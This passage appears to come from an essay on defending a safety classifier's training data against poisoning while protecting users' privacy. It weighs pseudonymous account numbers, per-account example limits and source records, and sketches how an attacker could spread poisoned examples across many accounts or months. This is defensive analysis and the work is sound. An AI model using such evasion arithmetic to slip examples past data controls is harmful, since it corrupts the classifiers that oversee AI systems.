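Developers can do that without revealing anyone's identity to the people who train the classifier. They can apply the limit on each account before removing the IDs. They can also replace each ID with a random number that stays the same across that account's examples. Staff could then see that account 7 supplied 18 examples, put them all in the same part for voting, or delete them together, without knowing whose account it is. A separate team could hold the list linking numbers to accounts and use it for bans and data erasure requests.

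The developer still has to decide how long each user keeps the same number. If the numbers change every month and the limit is five examples per number, one attacker could get 18 examples into the training data in four months. If the numbers never change, the developer gradually builds a file on each flagged user. Even without a name, five of the nurse's conversations together might reveal the town, the hospital and the ward.

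Numbers for each account also do little against somebody who opens 36 accounts. To link the accounts, the developer needs internet addresses, payment details or identity documents. Requiring a passport from every user would make fake accounts much harder to open, but it would tie users' most private conversations to a verified name, and the attackers it is mainly meant to catch may not exist.

A better compromise would be to keep detailed source records only for conversations that enter training. Huang and colleagues' pipeline started from 900 jailbreaks, while the imaginary election classifier flagged about 100,000 innocent conversations. The developer could delete most of those quickly and still trace every training example to its source. The developer would lose some evidence, because an attacker's rejected submissions might have helped link the accepted ones to each other, but the log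 would hold conversations from far fewer innocent people.
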